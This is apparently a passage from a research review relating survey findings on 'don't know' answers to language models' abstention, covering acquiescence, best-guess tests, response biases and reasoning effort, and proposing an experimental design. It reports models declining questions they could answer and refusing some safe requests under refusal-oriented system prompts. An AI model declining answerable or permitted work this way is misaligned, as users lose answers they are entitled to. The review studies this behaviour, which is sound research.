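People are also less consistent about what they decline than the models were in Ling and colleagues' tests. Some people say "don't know" more than others, and this tendency is stable. But according to *No Opinion/Don't Know Response Options*, only about 20% of people who say it in response to a particular question will say it again when asked the same question on another day. The models mostly declined again, even over three more tries. People probably don't learn much about an issue overnight, so mood, effort or chance must partly decide whether they answer.

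### Agreeing with anything

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Researchers can detect it by giving half of a sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If the percentages who agree in each half add up to more than 100%, some people must be agreeing whichever statement they are given.

People with no opinion should be especially prone to acquiescence, because they have no reason to disagree, so a filter that removes them should reduce it. McClendon tested this in 1991 with a filter that drew 11% of respondents, and found no reduction. Being swayed by the order of the answers is another sign that people are choosing without much thought, and the filter didn't reduce that either.

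This counts against the view that floaters are mostly people with nothing to say. But it is also hard to reconcile with Krosnick's view that acquiescence is another form of satisficing. If people agree with statements to save effort, "don't know" should give some of them an even easier option, and acquiescence should fall. People who take shortcuts may have different habits, with some agreeing and others declining, or 11% may be too few people to produce a visible change.

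### The standard a filter sets

Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz argued in 1989 that people also infer from a strong filter what kind of answer the researcher expects. When asked whether they have heard or read enough about an issue, they may expect the next question to be difficult and think a general feeling won't be good enough. A person who broadly favours higher pensions may then say "no", even though they could easily have answered a simple question about pensions.

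Such a person has an opinion and isn't necessarily being lazy, but has decided that the opinion doesn't meet the standard. This is close to the threshold view of cautious prompts, in which a model declines because the prompt raises the confidence it requires. *No Opinion/Don't Know Response Options* similarly describes people as differing in how much they know and have thought about an issue, with a filter making each of them choose a cut-off below which they will decline. Because nobody can tell where a person has put the cut-off, the slides recommend measuring knowledge and certainty directly. They also advise researchers never to offer the option, which is a much stronger conclusion than the mixed evidence supports.

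The small difference between strong and weak filters in the EenVandaag panel suggests that the standard doesn't always matter much. But the panel's members were unusually interested in current affairs, and most may have met either standard easily.

### A 2024 test of both explanations

For years, many survey organisations followed Krosnick's advice and left out the "don't know" option. Elkjær and Wlezien tested whether this was still reasonable in online surveys. They registered their hypotheses in advance and asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, offering half of them "don't know". Everyone could skip questions. People who weren't offered "don't know" skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while those who were offered it declined to answer 2,868 times, or 15% of the time.

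The share of respondents who declined varied widely by subject. It was 38.5% on the estate tax, 20% on a cut in capital gains tax, and roughly 6% to 13% on the other six issues, which included abortion and the minimum wage. People who did badly on a short political quiz were about twice as likely to decline as those who did well.

If floaters choose at random when they have to answer, they should pull the result towards an even split. The average pull across the eight issues was only 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. Floaters made up 15% of the sample, so a 1-point change means their answers differed from other people's by about 7 points on average. The largest change, 3 points on vaccine mandates, was the only statistically significant one, and with eight issues there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result by luck. Van de Maat likewise found that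 the balance of opinion in the Dutch panels hardly depended on whether people could decline.

The "don't know" option had larger effects on the 18% of people who got at most one of the five quiz questions right. The table shows how far their answers moved away from an even split when they had the option. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the option had no effect.

| Issue | Shift among the least informed | p-value |
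|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10 points | 0.019 |
| Abortion | 7.2 points | 0.012 |
| Infrastructure bill | 5.6 points | 0.023 |
| Transgender military service | 5.0 points | 0.096 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 points | 0.21 |
| Capital gains tax, border security, vaccine mandates | none in the expected direction | – |

Three clear results out of eight are more than chance would usually produce. On the five issues where answers shifted in the expected direction, the option made almost no difference to the best-informed people. Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that both explanations are partly right. Many of the least informed floaters have no opinion and guess when they have to answer, while better-informed floaters mostly have opinions and use the option to save effort.

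Leaving out the option can change how groups appear to differ in a survey. On abortion and the infrastructure bill, it reversed whether the best informed or the least informed people appeared more supportive. A researcher comparing rich and poor people could be misled in the same way, because income is related to political knowledge.

Random guessing alone may not explain the estate tax result, however. Among the least informed people who answered, 39% wanted to keep the tax when the option was offered, and about 49% did when it wasn't. Random guessing could produce a shift that large only if about nine in ten of these people were floaters. The estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true shift may be small enough for guessing to explain. Otherwise, the floaters must have leaned towards keeping the tax, perhaps because they reacted to the word "tax" or something else in the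 question, as people did with the Monetary Control Act.

Elkjær and Wlezien also asked everyone who gave an opinion how sure they were of it. People who'd had the chance to decline were surer by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and by 0.6 on the estate tax. If the option didn't change how sure the other people felt, the whole difference came from floaters declining to answer. For 15% of the sample to lower the average by 0.2, floaters must have been about 1.3 standard deviations less sure than everyone else. That is a large gap, given that their answers were only moderately different. It fits people with no opinion, but it also fits people with a weak preference who haven't made the effort to think it through.

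## Survey research on facts: what people who say "don't know" know

Nobody can mark an opinion right or wrong, so researchers have to judge floaters' opinions indirectly, for example by how consistent they are. Factual questions are easier to study. A researcher can ask people to name the chief justice of the United States, let them decline, and then find out how many of those who declined would have picked the right name. Declining a factual question is also closer to a model declining the Rosenblatt question.

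People may also use "don't know" differently for facts. In the opinion experiments, offering a "don't know" option didn't make answers more consistent over time. Hampton and colleagues found in *Rumsfeld Effect* that it did for factual knowledge, but not for conceptual knowledge or questions about personal identity. This makes sense if people say "don't know" to factual questions when they would otherwise guess, because guesses change from one day to the next. If a model declines for the same reason, its answers to the questions it declines should vary more than its other answers when it has to answer each question several times.

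### Mondak's case against offering "don't know"

Political scientists usually measure political knowledge by counting a person's right answers in a short quiz, so a wrong answer and a "don't know" both score zero. Mondak (1999), in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, analysed the two separately and found different patterns, whereas the patterns should have been the same if both responses simply meant ignorance. He suggested that the difference may arise because knowledge comes in degrees, so that someone who declines may know part of the answer, and because personality may affect whether people are willing to guess.

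Suppose two people take a ten-question quiz with three options per question, and each knows four of the answers. One guesses at the other six, gets two right by luck and scores six, while the more cautious one declines to answer them and scores four. The gap would be wider if both had some idea of the answers to those six, because the guesses would then be better than chance.

In *Developing valid knowledge scales* (2001), Mondak compared ways of handling "don't know" in a 1998 pilot for the National Election Studies and in a survey around Tallahassee, Florida. He recommended multiple-choice questions that don't explicitly offer "don't know" as an option, which is standard practice in educational testing. If models are like the people he describes, some will decline more often than others only because they are less willing to guess, and telling them to answer will produce more correct answers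 than random guessing would.

Miller and Orr wanted to remove the "don't know" option. In a web survey, they compared encouraging "don't know", discouraging it and leaving it out, and people appeared to know the most when it was left out. But lucky guesses alone would raise the scores. If 30% of people would have declined a three-option question and all of them guess at random instead, the share of right answers rises by ten percentage points without anyone knowing more.

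Pew Research Center (2010), by contrast, often asks people whether they "happen to know" a fact, to make clear that not knowing is fine. Many people just say "No", and the interviewer moves on. It also suggests adding "or don't you know" to the question. Like a mild caution prompt, both wordings make it easier to decline and don't mention mistakes. On Mondak's view, they also hide some of what people know.

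### Asking for a best guess

The most direct test of hidden knowledge is to let people decline to answer and then ask them to answer anyway. In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) asked people who had chosen "don't know" for a "best guess". These guesses were statistically no better than chance. Sturgis and colleagues concluded that these people had little partial knowledge, and advised caution about adopting Mondak's recommendations.

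A model that declined as these people did would, if forced to choose, correctly answer about a quarter of its declined questions with four options and half with two. Models scored 66% on the true-or-false puzzles they had declined, well above the 50% expected by chance, although GPT-5.4-nano did no better than chance on the harder set. GPT-4o was further from the human pattern. If its other answers stayed the same under the warning, it would have correctly answered about 60% of the questions it declined, compared with 25% by chance.

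*Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* estimates, from several earlier studies including this one, that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still choose "don't know" on a multiple-choice question. On the same assumption as before, and after correcting for lucky guesses, GPT-4o declined about half of the questions it could answer. The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4o, because its prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and people given that warning might also decline more questions they could answer.

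The best-guess test assumes that a guess reveals whatever partial knowledge a person has. There are several ways it could fail to:

- Someone who declined to save effort may also guess without much thought. Krosnick's account of satisficing makes this a serious possibility, because asking again doesn't give a tired person a reason to try harder.
- A little knowledge barely improves a guess. Suppose a third of the decliners can rule out one of four options and the rest know nothing. They will guess right 27.8% of the time instead of 25%, and a study with 500 guesses would usually miss the difference.
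- False beliefs can cancel out true ones. If some people half remember the right name and others half remember a wrong one, the group can score exactly at chance even though few of its members are picking at random.

People may not try hard when they guess, so a poor guess may understate what they knew when they declined. Low effort is probably less of a problem with models, but as with the logic puzzles, a second try may produce an answer that the first did not. A good guess from a model may therefore overstate the information it had available when it declined.

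### Two introductions to the same quiz

A follow-up question is put only to the people who declined under one wording. To find out whether the wording leads people to say "don't know" when they know the answer, Robert Luskin and John Bullock randomly assigned people different introductions to the same factual questions. One encouraged them to guess, much like a prompt that tells a model to answer anyway. Another made it easy to say "don't know", much like a prompt that tells a model to decline if it isn't sure.

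Luskin and Bullock ran two national survey experiments and published the results in 2011. The blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011) quotes their conclusion. Discouraging "don't know" improved scores only slightly on open-ended questions, where people had to supply their own answers. It improved scores on multiple-choice questions "spuriously", through lucky guesses. Luskin and Bullock concluded that people who say "don't know" do not appear to have "large caches of hidden knowledge."

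The open-ended questions provide more convincing evidence because people can't easily name an official by guessing. If people had been holding back answers they knew, encouraging them to answer should have produced many more correct answers than it did.

Zong and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit the equivalent prediction for a model, which is that ordering it to answer questions without listed options would add few right answers. On PopQA, which lists no options, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's best guesses were right on 22% to 31% of the questions it had declined. Some of these may have been lucky, since some PopQA questions ask for a country or an occupation, which is easier to guess, but there were far too many right answers for the model to have known nothing.

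Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated the test on three online platforms. They replicated Luskin and Bullock's result on the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey, and on Google Surveys. But people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, behaved more like the models and said "don't know" even when they had relevant knowledge.

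Brown and Pope argue that Mechanical Turk workers decline questions they could have answered because experience has taught them to avoid errors. Their work often includes attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading carefully, and other forms of quality control. If this explanation is right, training that penalizes mistakes should also make a model decline questions it could answer, and a cautious prompt could bring out that existing tendency.

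But Brown and Pope compared platforms with different people on them, and didn't give some workers more attention checks than others. The result could also occur if workers looked up answers. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) report that as many as 41% of participants in some online studies have used outside sources for factual questions. If workers search when an introduction discourages "don't know", they will seem to have known the answers. People on the other two platforms could also search, so this explanation works only if Mechanical Turk workers were more likely to do it.

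### Whether decliners know less than people who get it wrong

Mondak's argument suggests that people who answer correctly know the most, people who decline know somewhat less, and people who answer wrongly know the least. Jessee (2015), in *“Don’t Know” Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, tested this without asking anyone to guess. He used an item response model, a statistical method that estimates each person's knowledge from their pattern of replies to many questions and can then show which replies are typical of people who know a lot or a little.

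People who declined to answer knew less than those who answered, whether wrongly or correctly. Jessee found the same pattern among high and low scorers on each of five common personality measures. So the results don't support the idea that "don't know" means ignorance when a bold person says it but partial knowledge when a timid person does.

A model that follows this pattern should have less relevant information about the questions it declines than about those it gets wrong. Researchers could test this by rewording both kinds of question several times and requiring an answer each time. The model should then answer correctly more often on the questions it originally got wrong.

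Jessee's method relies on a person's other replies being a good guide to what they know about the question they declined. But someone who is reluctant to guess will decline many questions and give few right answers, which can look much like ignorance. Winkler (2024), in *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge*, tried to separate reluctance from ignorance by reanalysing telephone interviews with 950 American students in their last year of high school. She treated each reply as two steps, first whether the student answered and then whether the answer was right.

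A model that allowed for students' willingness to answer fitted the data much better than one that counted every "don't know" as a wrong answer. Students differed far more in their willingness to answer (variance 4.30) than in their knowledge (variance 0.74). Students who knew more were usually more willing to answer (correlation 0.64), but there were many exceptions. Allowing for willingness cut the knowledge gap between young men and young women by 44%, although a significant gap remained.

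Winkler's results support Mondak's claim that willingness to answer is partly a separate trait. They don't show that decliners were hiding knowledge, because she estimated knowledge from the questions that students chose to answer. Jessee may still be right about the average "don't know". The wide range of abstention rates on the Arctic questions suggests that models also differ in willingness to answer. A model that declines more often than another doesn't necessarily know less.

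### How easy the wrong answers are

The share of people who answer a factual question correctly also depends on the wrong options. In 2012, 34% of people in a Pew survey correctly picked John Roberts as chief justice from a list with Stephen Breyer, William Rehnquist and Harry Reid. In an academic election survey the same year, 69% picked him from a list with David Cole, Anthony Kennedy and Larry Thompson. Bullock and Rader (2021), in *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, suspected that the lists explained most of the gap, but the surveys differed in other ways, so they ran an experiment.

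Bullock and Rader gave 2,080 American adults questions about the Supreme Court and the Senate, always with "don't know" available. On the question about the chief justice, the difficult wrong options were Rehnquist, Earl Warren, Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia, all of whom had served on the court. The easy ones, such as Homer Stille Cummings and Mark Rockefeller, had never been prominent. They also varied whether people saw three options or five, and gave some people no options.

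Using difficult options instead of easy ones lowered the share of right answers by 24 percentage points. Using five options instead of three lowered it by 12 points. Choosing from five difficult options raised the share by 6 points compared with having to supply the answer, while choosing from three easy options raised it by 35.

Blind guessing can't explain much of this. Someone who picks at random does just as well with difficult options as with easy ones. Going from three options to five should lower a blind guesser's success from 33% to 20%, so blind guessing could produce a 12-point fall only if nine in ten people were doing it. Many people must have been using partial knowledge, perhaps by recognising a name or ruling others out.

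This is consistent with Sturgis and colleagues. Partial knowledge can be common among people who answer and rare among those who decline, since having some idea is a good reason to answer. But it limits what a best-guess test can show. Someone who faintly remembers the name "Roberts" might pick him over three unknown lawyers but miss him in a list of famous judges, so researchers would find hidden knowledge only with the first list.

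The same should be true of models. "Golden Gate" is easy to rule out as the answer to a question about who received an award. If researchers replaced it with another engineer's name, GPT-4o might get fewer of its declined questions right when forced to answer. It would then seem to have declined fewer questions it could answer, even if the warning had the same effect on which questions it declined.

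### The confidence of those who still answer

The share of people who say "don't know" to a question is a good clue to how sure the others are of their answers, though not a direct measure. Graham (2021), in *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”*, analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys between 1993 and 2019. The percentage of people who said "don't know" explained about half of the variation in average confidence among those who answered. For questions about whether people liked two recent presidents and ten Democratic candidates, it explained more than 90%.

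Graham explains this with a threshold model. When a question is harder or less familiar, everyone's confidence falls, so more people drop below the threshold and those who still answer are less sure. Differences in wording, among other things, could account for the half of the variation that the percentage doesn't explain, since Graham found the relation most reliable for comparing similar questions.

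A caution prompt changes the instructions but not the questions, so the threshold model makes a different prediction for it. The table compares three changes that would each raise a language model's rate of declining from 16% to 50%, assuming its confidence follows a bell curve across questions. Confidence is in standard deviations above the original threshold.

| What changes | Declined | Average confidence in the remaining answers |
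|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 1.3 |
| Confidence falls on every question | 50% | 0.8 |
| The threshold rises | 50% | 1.8 |
| The model also declines at random | 50% | 1.3 |

Graham's finding matches the second row, where more declining goes with less confidence. If caution only raises the threshold for answering, more declining should go with more confidence in the answers the model still gives. If the model declines without regard to confidence, average confidence in those answers should stay the same. These predictions assume that the wording doesn't affect the measure of confidence, which is hard to guarantee when a model has to state its confidence in the same reply.

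The relation was reversed in Elkjær and Wlezien's opinion experiment, where people were surer of the opinions they gave when they had the option to decline.

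## How far language models share people's survey biases

Survey researchers' explanations of "don't know" answers apply to language models only if models respond to wording in ways similar to people. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with nine models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. They changed opinion questions from Pew surveys in five ways known to affect people's answers.

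| Change to the question | Usual effect on people |
|---|---|
| Turn a choice between two views into "Wouldn't you agree that...?" | More people take the suggested view (acquiescence) |
| Swap "not allow" and "forbid" | Answers differ, although the meaning is the same |
| Reverse the order of the answers | People favour answers near the top of a written list |
| Add "don't know" to a scale that has a middle answer | Some people move from the middle to "don't know" (opinion floating) |
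| Remove the middle answer | People move to the mild answers on either side |

The study also tested three kinds of spelling error, which people ignore. No model shifted in the human direction on all five changes that sway people, and every model reacted to the spelling errors. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but spelling errors significantly changed its answers on three of the five sets of questions. Models trained on human feedback generally reacted less than their base versions to those five changes and more to the spelling errors.

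People who are sure of an opinion are harder to sway. But for seven of the nine models, the variation in a model's answers over 50 tries didn't predict how far a change of wording would shift them, and for the other two the relation was weak. These models are now several generations old, but the result is a reason not to assume that wording has the most effect where a model is least certain.

### What the floating test counts

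Tjuatja and colleagues gave language models a survey question about how many of your neighbours share your political views, with answers from "All of them" to "None of them". They then added a "Don't know" option and measured how much less often a model chose the middle answer, "About half". This measure is based on the idea that people without a view choose the middle answer when "Don't know" isn't offered.

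Adding "don't know" to a factual question gives researchers much more information than the floating test does. They can count every answer that "don't know" replaces and check how many of them were right. The floating test has no right answers, and it doesn't count a model's move from "All of them" to "Don't know". A language model also has no neighbours, so "Don't know" is arguably its best answer under either wording.

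A model could pass the test by choosing at random. It would pick "About half" 20% of the time from five answers and 16.7% of the time from six, a shift in the same direction as people's. Adding a placebo option would show how much of the shift comes from the longer list.

### Saying yes or no out of habit

The test for acquiescence also had a problem, because "yes" and "no" are ambiguous replies to "Wouldn't you agree...?", as Braun (2025) points out in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Braun gave five newer models about 38,000 question variations based on legal texts in English, German and Polish. In one task, a model had to label a contract clause "Valid" or "Void". In other versions, it had to answer "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

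When Braun replaced the labels with a plain yes/no question in English, all five models rejected the first label more often, with increases of 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that models lean towards "no" in English, even when "no" means agreement, whereas people lean towards "yes". The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The "disagree" questions don't support this conclusion. Braun compares how often a model answered "no" to them with how often it had chosen the second label, such as "Void". But answering "no" when asked if you disagree that a clause is valid means you think it is valid, which is the first label. All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen that label.

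The survey check for acquiescence works here too, since "yes" answers to a question and its opposite should total 100%. These are the totals from Braun's English counts:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree...?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree...?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
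| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes", as people do, and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. In Polish, all five lean towards "yes", with totals of 107% to 162%. The German results are mixed, with totals of 85% to 134%. Some of the excess over 100% may come from confusion, because "Do you disagree...?" is an awkward question.

The original rise in "no" answers may have come from the order of the labels. In the version with labels, a preference for whichever option comes first would have inflated the first label's count. Replacing the labels with "yes" and "no" would remove that advantage, which would look like a move towards "no".

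*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with World Values Survey questions in which models' sensitivity to wording mirrored human biases. The evidence that models differ from people is therefore less consistent than the first two studies suggest.

The direction of the habit also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences with words such as "probably" and "must". In a typical question, they stated that Savir must be at the party and asked, "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" In another version, they asked whether it was false, which reverses the right answer. Because only some of the inferences were valid, a model couldn't do well on all of them by always giving the same reply.

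Fifteen models did better when the right answer was "yes", and 14 did better when it was "no". The answer on which a model did better also changed between sizes of the same model.

| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is right | Accuracy when "no" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 94% | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 64% |
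| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 82% |

Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on both kinds of question. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the open models where they could, so these figures mostly reflect answers given without it.

### Why a yes/no question needs a reversed twin

Researchers sometimes measure a model's uncertainty by asking "Can you answer this correctly?" A "no" may reflect low confidence or just a tendency to say "no". Also asking the opposite question, such as "Would you get this wrong?", helps separate the two.

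Suppose a model answers "no" to the first question 40% of the time but "yes" to the oppositely worded question only 20% of the time. Both answers express doubt, so a model that followed the content would give them equally often. If the model's lean towards "no" is equally strong under both wordings, it adds ten points to the first figure and takes ten from the second, which means the model lacks confidence in about 30% of its answers.

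Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to check their measure of how readily models act. Seven of the 16 models stayed on the same side, cautious or eager, under all three reversed wordings. Four switched sides under all three, so their original caution was a preference for one of the answer words.

Personality questionnaires have a similar problem. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models' answers to statements worded for and against the same traits. It concluded that response habits explain most of the models' apparent consistency. The difference persisted for the main personality traits when the analysis excluded reversed statements containing negation.

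The twin question needs careful wording, because adding "not" may introduce a new bias. "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. When Hasan and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", it was right 78.5% of the time. When they used "not correct" and "not valid" instead, it was right only 17.5% of the time, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%.

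A reverse-worded version of a question also can't show whether a model's doubt is justified. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' assessments of themselves contain some information, but that its direction differs between models. Researchers still have to compare the replies with the answers models give to the same questions when they can't decline.

### What effort means for a model

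Krosnick's idea that people say "don't know" to save effort, a form of satisficing, is harder to apply to models, because a model doesn't get tired during an interview or hurry to finish it. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) nevertheless suggests that satisficing could help explain models' answers too.

The closest equivalent to effort in a language model is the amount of computation it does before answering. A model does roughly the same amount for each token (a word or part of a word), so it can do more by writing a longer chain of reasoning. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) measures effort by the number of reasoning tokens, which it controls by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or by adding "Wait" when a model would otherwise stop too soon.

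If models decline to save effort, longer reasoning should make them decline fewer of the questions they could have answered. There is no reason to expect the same for questions that have no answer.

The best-known evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram and the dog's weight is missing. It compared two models trained for reasoning with the ordinary versions they were made from. The reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average.

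Raising the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it declined to answer unanswerable ones about as often or less often. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

The fall in declining isn't clear support for satisficing, because a model that stops declining unanswerable questions is making more mistakes. The result doesn't show whether reasoning also reduced unwarranted declining. Reasoning training also changes more than effort. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for correct answers biases them towards giving a definite answer, which could happen however long they reason.

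### Varying the reasoning

More recent experiments show that reasoning can help or hurt when a model should decline. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) told models that a task might lack information and to abstain if it did. Reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The reasoning models needed no more than about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but they kept reasoning after that.

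Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained several small models to stop reasoning once they had determined whether information was missing. Their reasoning became 44% shorter on average, and their abstention performance improved by 14.7%, without reducing their ability to answer. In this case, less reasoning led the models to decline more often, but the extra declines were correct.

In the same study, the 83 participants didn't use "not answerable" as a shortcut. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. They spent longer on questions worth more points, as satisficing would predict.

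Reasoning had the opposite effect in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, which removed the right answer from mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was correct. All six models abstained more often when they wrote out their reasoning first.

| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed, direct → reasoning | Abstained with it removed, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3% → 97.5% | 84.5% → 85.6% |
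| GPT-5-nano | 93.5% → 94.1% | 79.9% → 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 47.7% → 95.3% | 41.6% → 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 28.0% → 78.1% | 36.4% → 47.8% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 93.9% → 96.2% | 85.5% → 90.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.4% → 96.5% | 18.4% → 83.8% |

A model can detect that the correct answer isn't among the options by working out the answer itself. If a question lacks necessary information, the model can't work out an answer, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to make up the missing details. The GPT-5 models probably changed little because they reason before replying even when the prompt asks for no explanation.

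Raising a model's effort setting sometimes makes little difference. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on requests to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest effort setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error of about seven points. Changing the prompt had a larger effect.

Few experiments vary how much a model reasons and also measure unwarranted declining. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) added an abstain option to medical questions, including ones that had a right answer. Asking models to reason step by step had little effect on how often they abstained or on their accuracy. This is therefore a weak test of satisficing, which predicts fewer declines only if the extra effort helps the model find answers.

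The logic puzzle results fit satisficing better, because consistency checks led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer "Unknown" less often. But the checking procedure could also change verdicts directly, so it did more than give the model time to think.

Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, measured how often models diagnosed cases without enough information and how often they declined cases with enough. Psychiatrists judged whether each of 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital contained enough information for a diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly gave a diagnosis in 24.2% of the insufficient cases with reasoning off, 18.9% with a limit of 128 reasoning tokens and 23.2% with a limit of 2,048. At the highest limit, it still declined 71.4% of the cases that the psychiatrists considered sufficient. Its d-prime at that limit was only about 0.2, so even with room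 to reason, it declined most cases largely regardless of whether the note contained enough information.

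## Designing a test that separates uncertainty from compliance

To separate the three views, a researcher has to ask a model the same questions under several wordings and measure its confidence under one that gives it no option to decline. The closest existing experiment concerned unsafe requests. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). For example, one kind told models to refuse requests that might enable harm, and another told them to answer directly when possible.

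They calculated d-prime and the criterion by counting a refusal as the response. Of the variation that other factors did not explain, the kind of prompt explained 29% for the criterion but only 8% for d-prime. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. At a d-prime of 2.35, which is typical of their results, the average difference in criterion means that a model would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the refusal prompts, compared with 73% and 4% under the answering prompts.

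Those figures are consistent with a shifted threshold. But judging whether a request is unsafe is different from doubting an answer, and none of the eight prompts was an irrelevant instruction, which would have measured the effect of adding any text at all. The three commercial models were also tested on only about 30 requests each.

### The conditions

A test of uncertainty could use eight conditions. The model would get every question in every condition, each time in a fresh session, so its earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, as they can in surveys of people.

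| Condition | Options | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Four answers | "Choose the best option." |
| Neutral option | Four answers, "I don't know" | The same |
| Mild caution | Four answers, "I don't know" | Adds "Wrong answers lose points, so answer only if you are probably right." |
| Medium caution | Four answers, "I don't know" | The same, ending "fairly sure" |
| Strong caution | Four answers, "I don't know" | The same, ending "almost certain" |
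| Encouragement to guess | Four answers, "I don't know" | Adds "Wrong answers lose nothing, so give your best guess if you are unsure." |
| Placebo option | Four answers, "I don't know", "Cerulean" | "Choose the best option." |
| Irrelevant instruction | Four answers, "I don't know" | Adds "These questions come from several sources and are in no particular order." |

Comparing the forced answer with the neutral option shows the effect of being able to decline, and comparing the neutral option with the cautions shows the effect of the warning. The irrelevant instruction shows how much of the warning's effect any extra sentence of the same length would have. The encouragement is like the introduction that Luskin and Bullock used to get people to guess. "Cerulean" appears next to "I don't know" instead of replacing it, so a model can't work out by elimination that "Cerulean" means "undetermined".

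Each condition should change only one thing. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* changed both the speaker and the wording when it tested an insistent user, so its results don't show which change raised the rate of declining.

The cautions use words because numbers often have little effect on whether models decline. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 leading models almost never declined, whether the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point or 100. Kumaran and colleagues had more success with stated confidence thresholds, which they raised from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold as given. When it was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%. A short pilot should therefore check that the three cautions produce clearly different rates of declining, and that no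 rate is close to 0% or 100%.

### The questions

A reasonable set would have 1,000 questions with answers and 200 without. The researcher first asks each question 20 times in the forced condition, shuffling the options, as Kumaran and colleagues did to measure difficulty. Questions the model gets right at least 18 times count as known, those it gets right 9 to 17 times as borderline, and the rest as unknown. A model that guesses evenly among four options would get nine or more right only about 4% of the time.

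Known questions are the best test of compliance, because a model has little reason to decline them however cautious it is. Borderline questions show where the threshold is. The unknown questions need to be divided further, since a model may pick the same wrong answer to some of them nearly every time. On those it is confidently mistaken, and a higher threshold wouldn't make it decline.

The unanswerable questions should look like the answerable ones. For instance, a researcher could ask who won the Rosenblatt Award in a year before the prize existed, so that the question differs from an answerable one only in the year.

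Each yes/no question needs a reversed version. A model that always says "yes" gets only one of the two right, so a question should count as known only if the model answers both versions correctly. Dong and colleagues separated a preference for "no" from real caution by averaging a model's thresholds under the two wordings, which cancels that preference.

### How many wordings to use

A researcher who tests one cautious sentence can't tell whether the result is due to caution or to that sentence. Adding questions doesn't help, as Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows with a formula for the error in an average. Leaving out the terms that don't matter here, it is

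error variance = Q/N + P/V + QP/(NV) + noise/(NVR)

where N is the number of questions, V the number of wordings and R the number of repeats. Q is the variance between questions, P is the variance between wordings, and QP is the extra variance from particular wordings suiting particular questions. Only V reduces the second term. If the rate of declining varies between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test with one paraphrase has a typical error of at least 10 points, whether it uses 500 questions or 50,000. Ten paraphrases cut that part of the error to about 3 points.

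Messing recommends running a small pilot to find the largest source of variance, then using the budget to reduce it. On MMLU, the wording hardly mattered. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and differences between questions made up most of the variance. Sending each prompt three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's best allocation.

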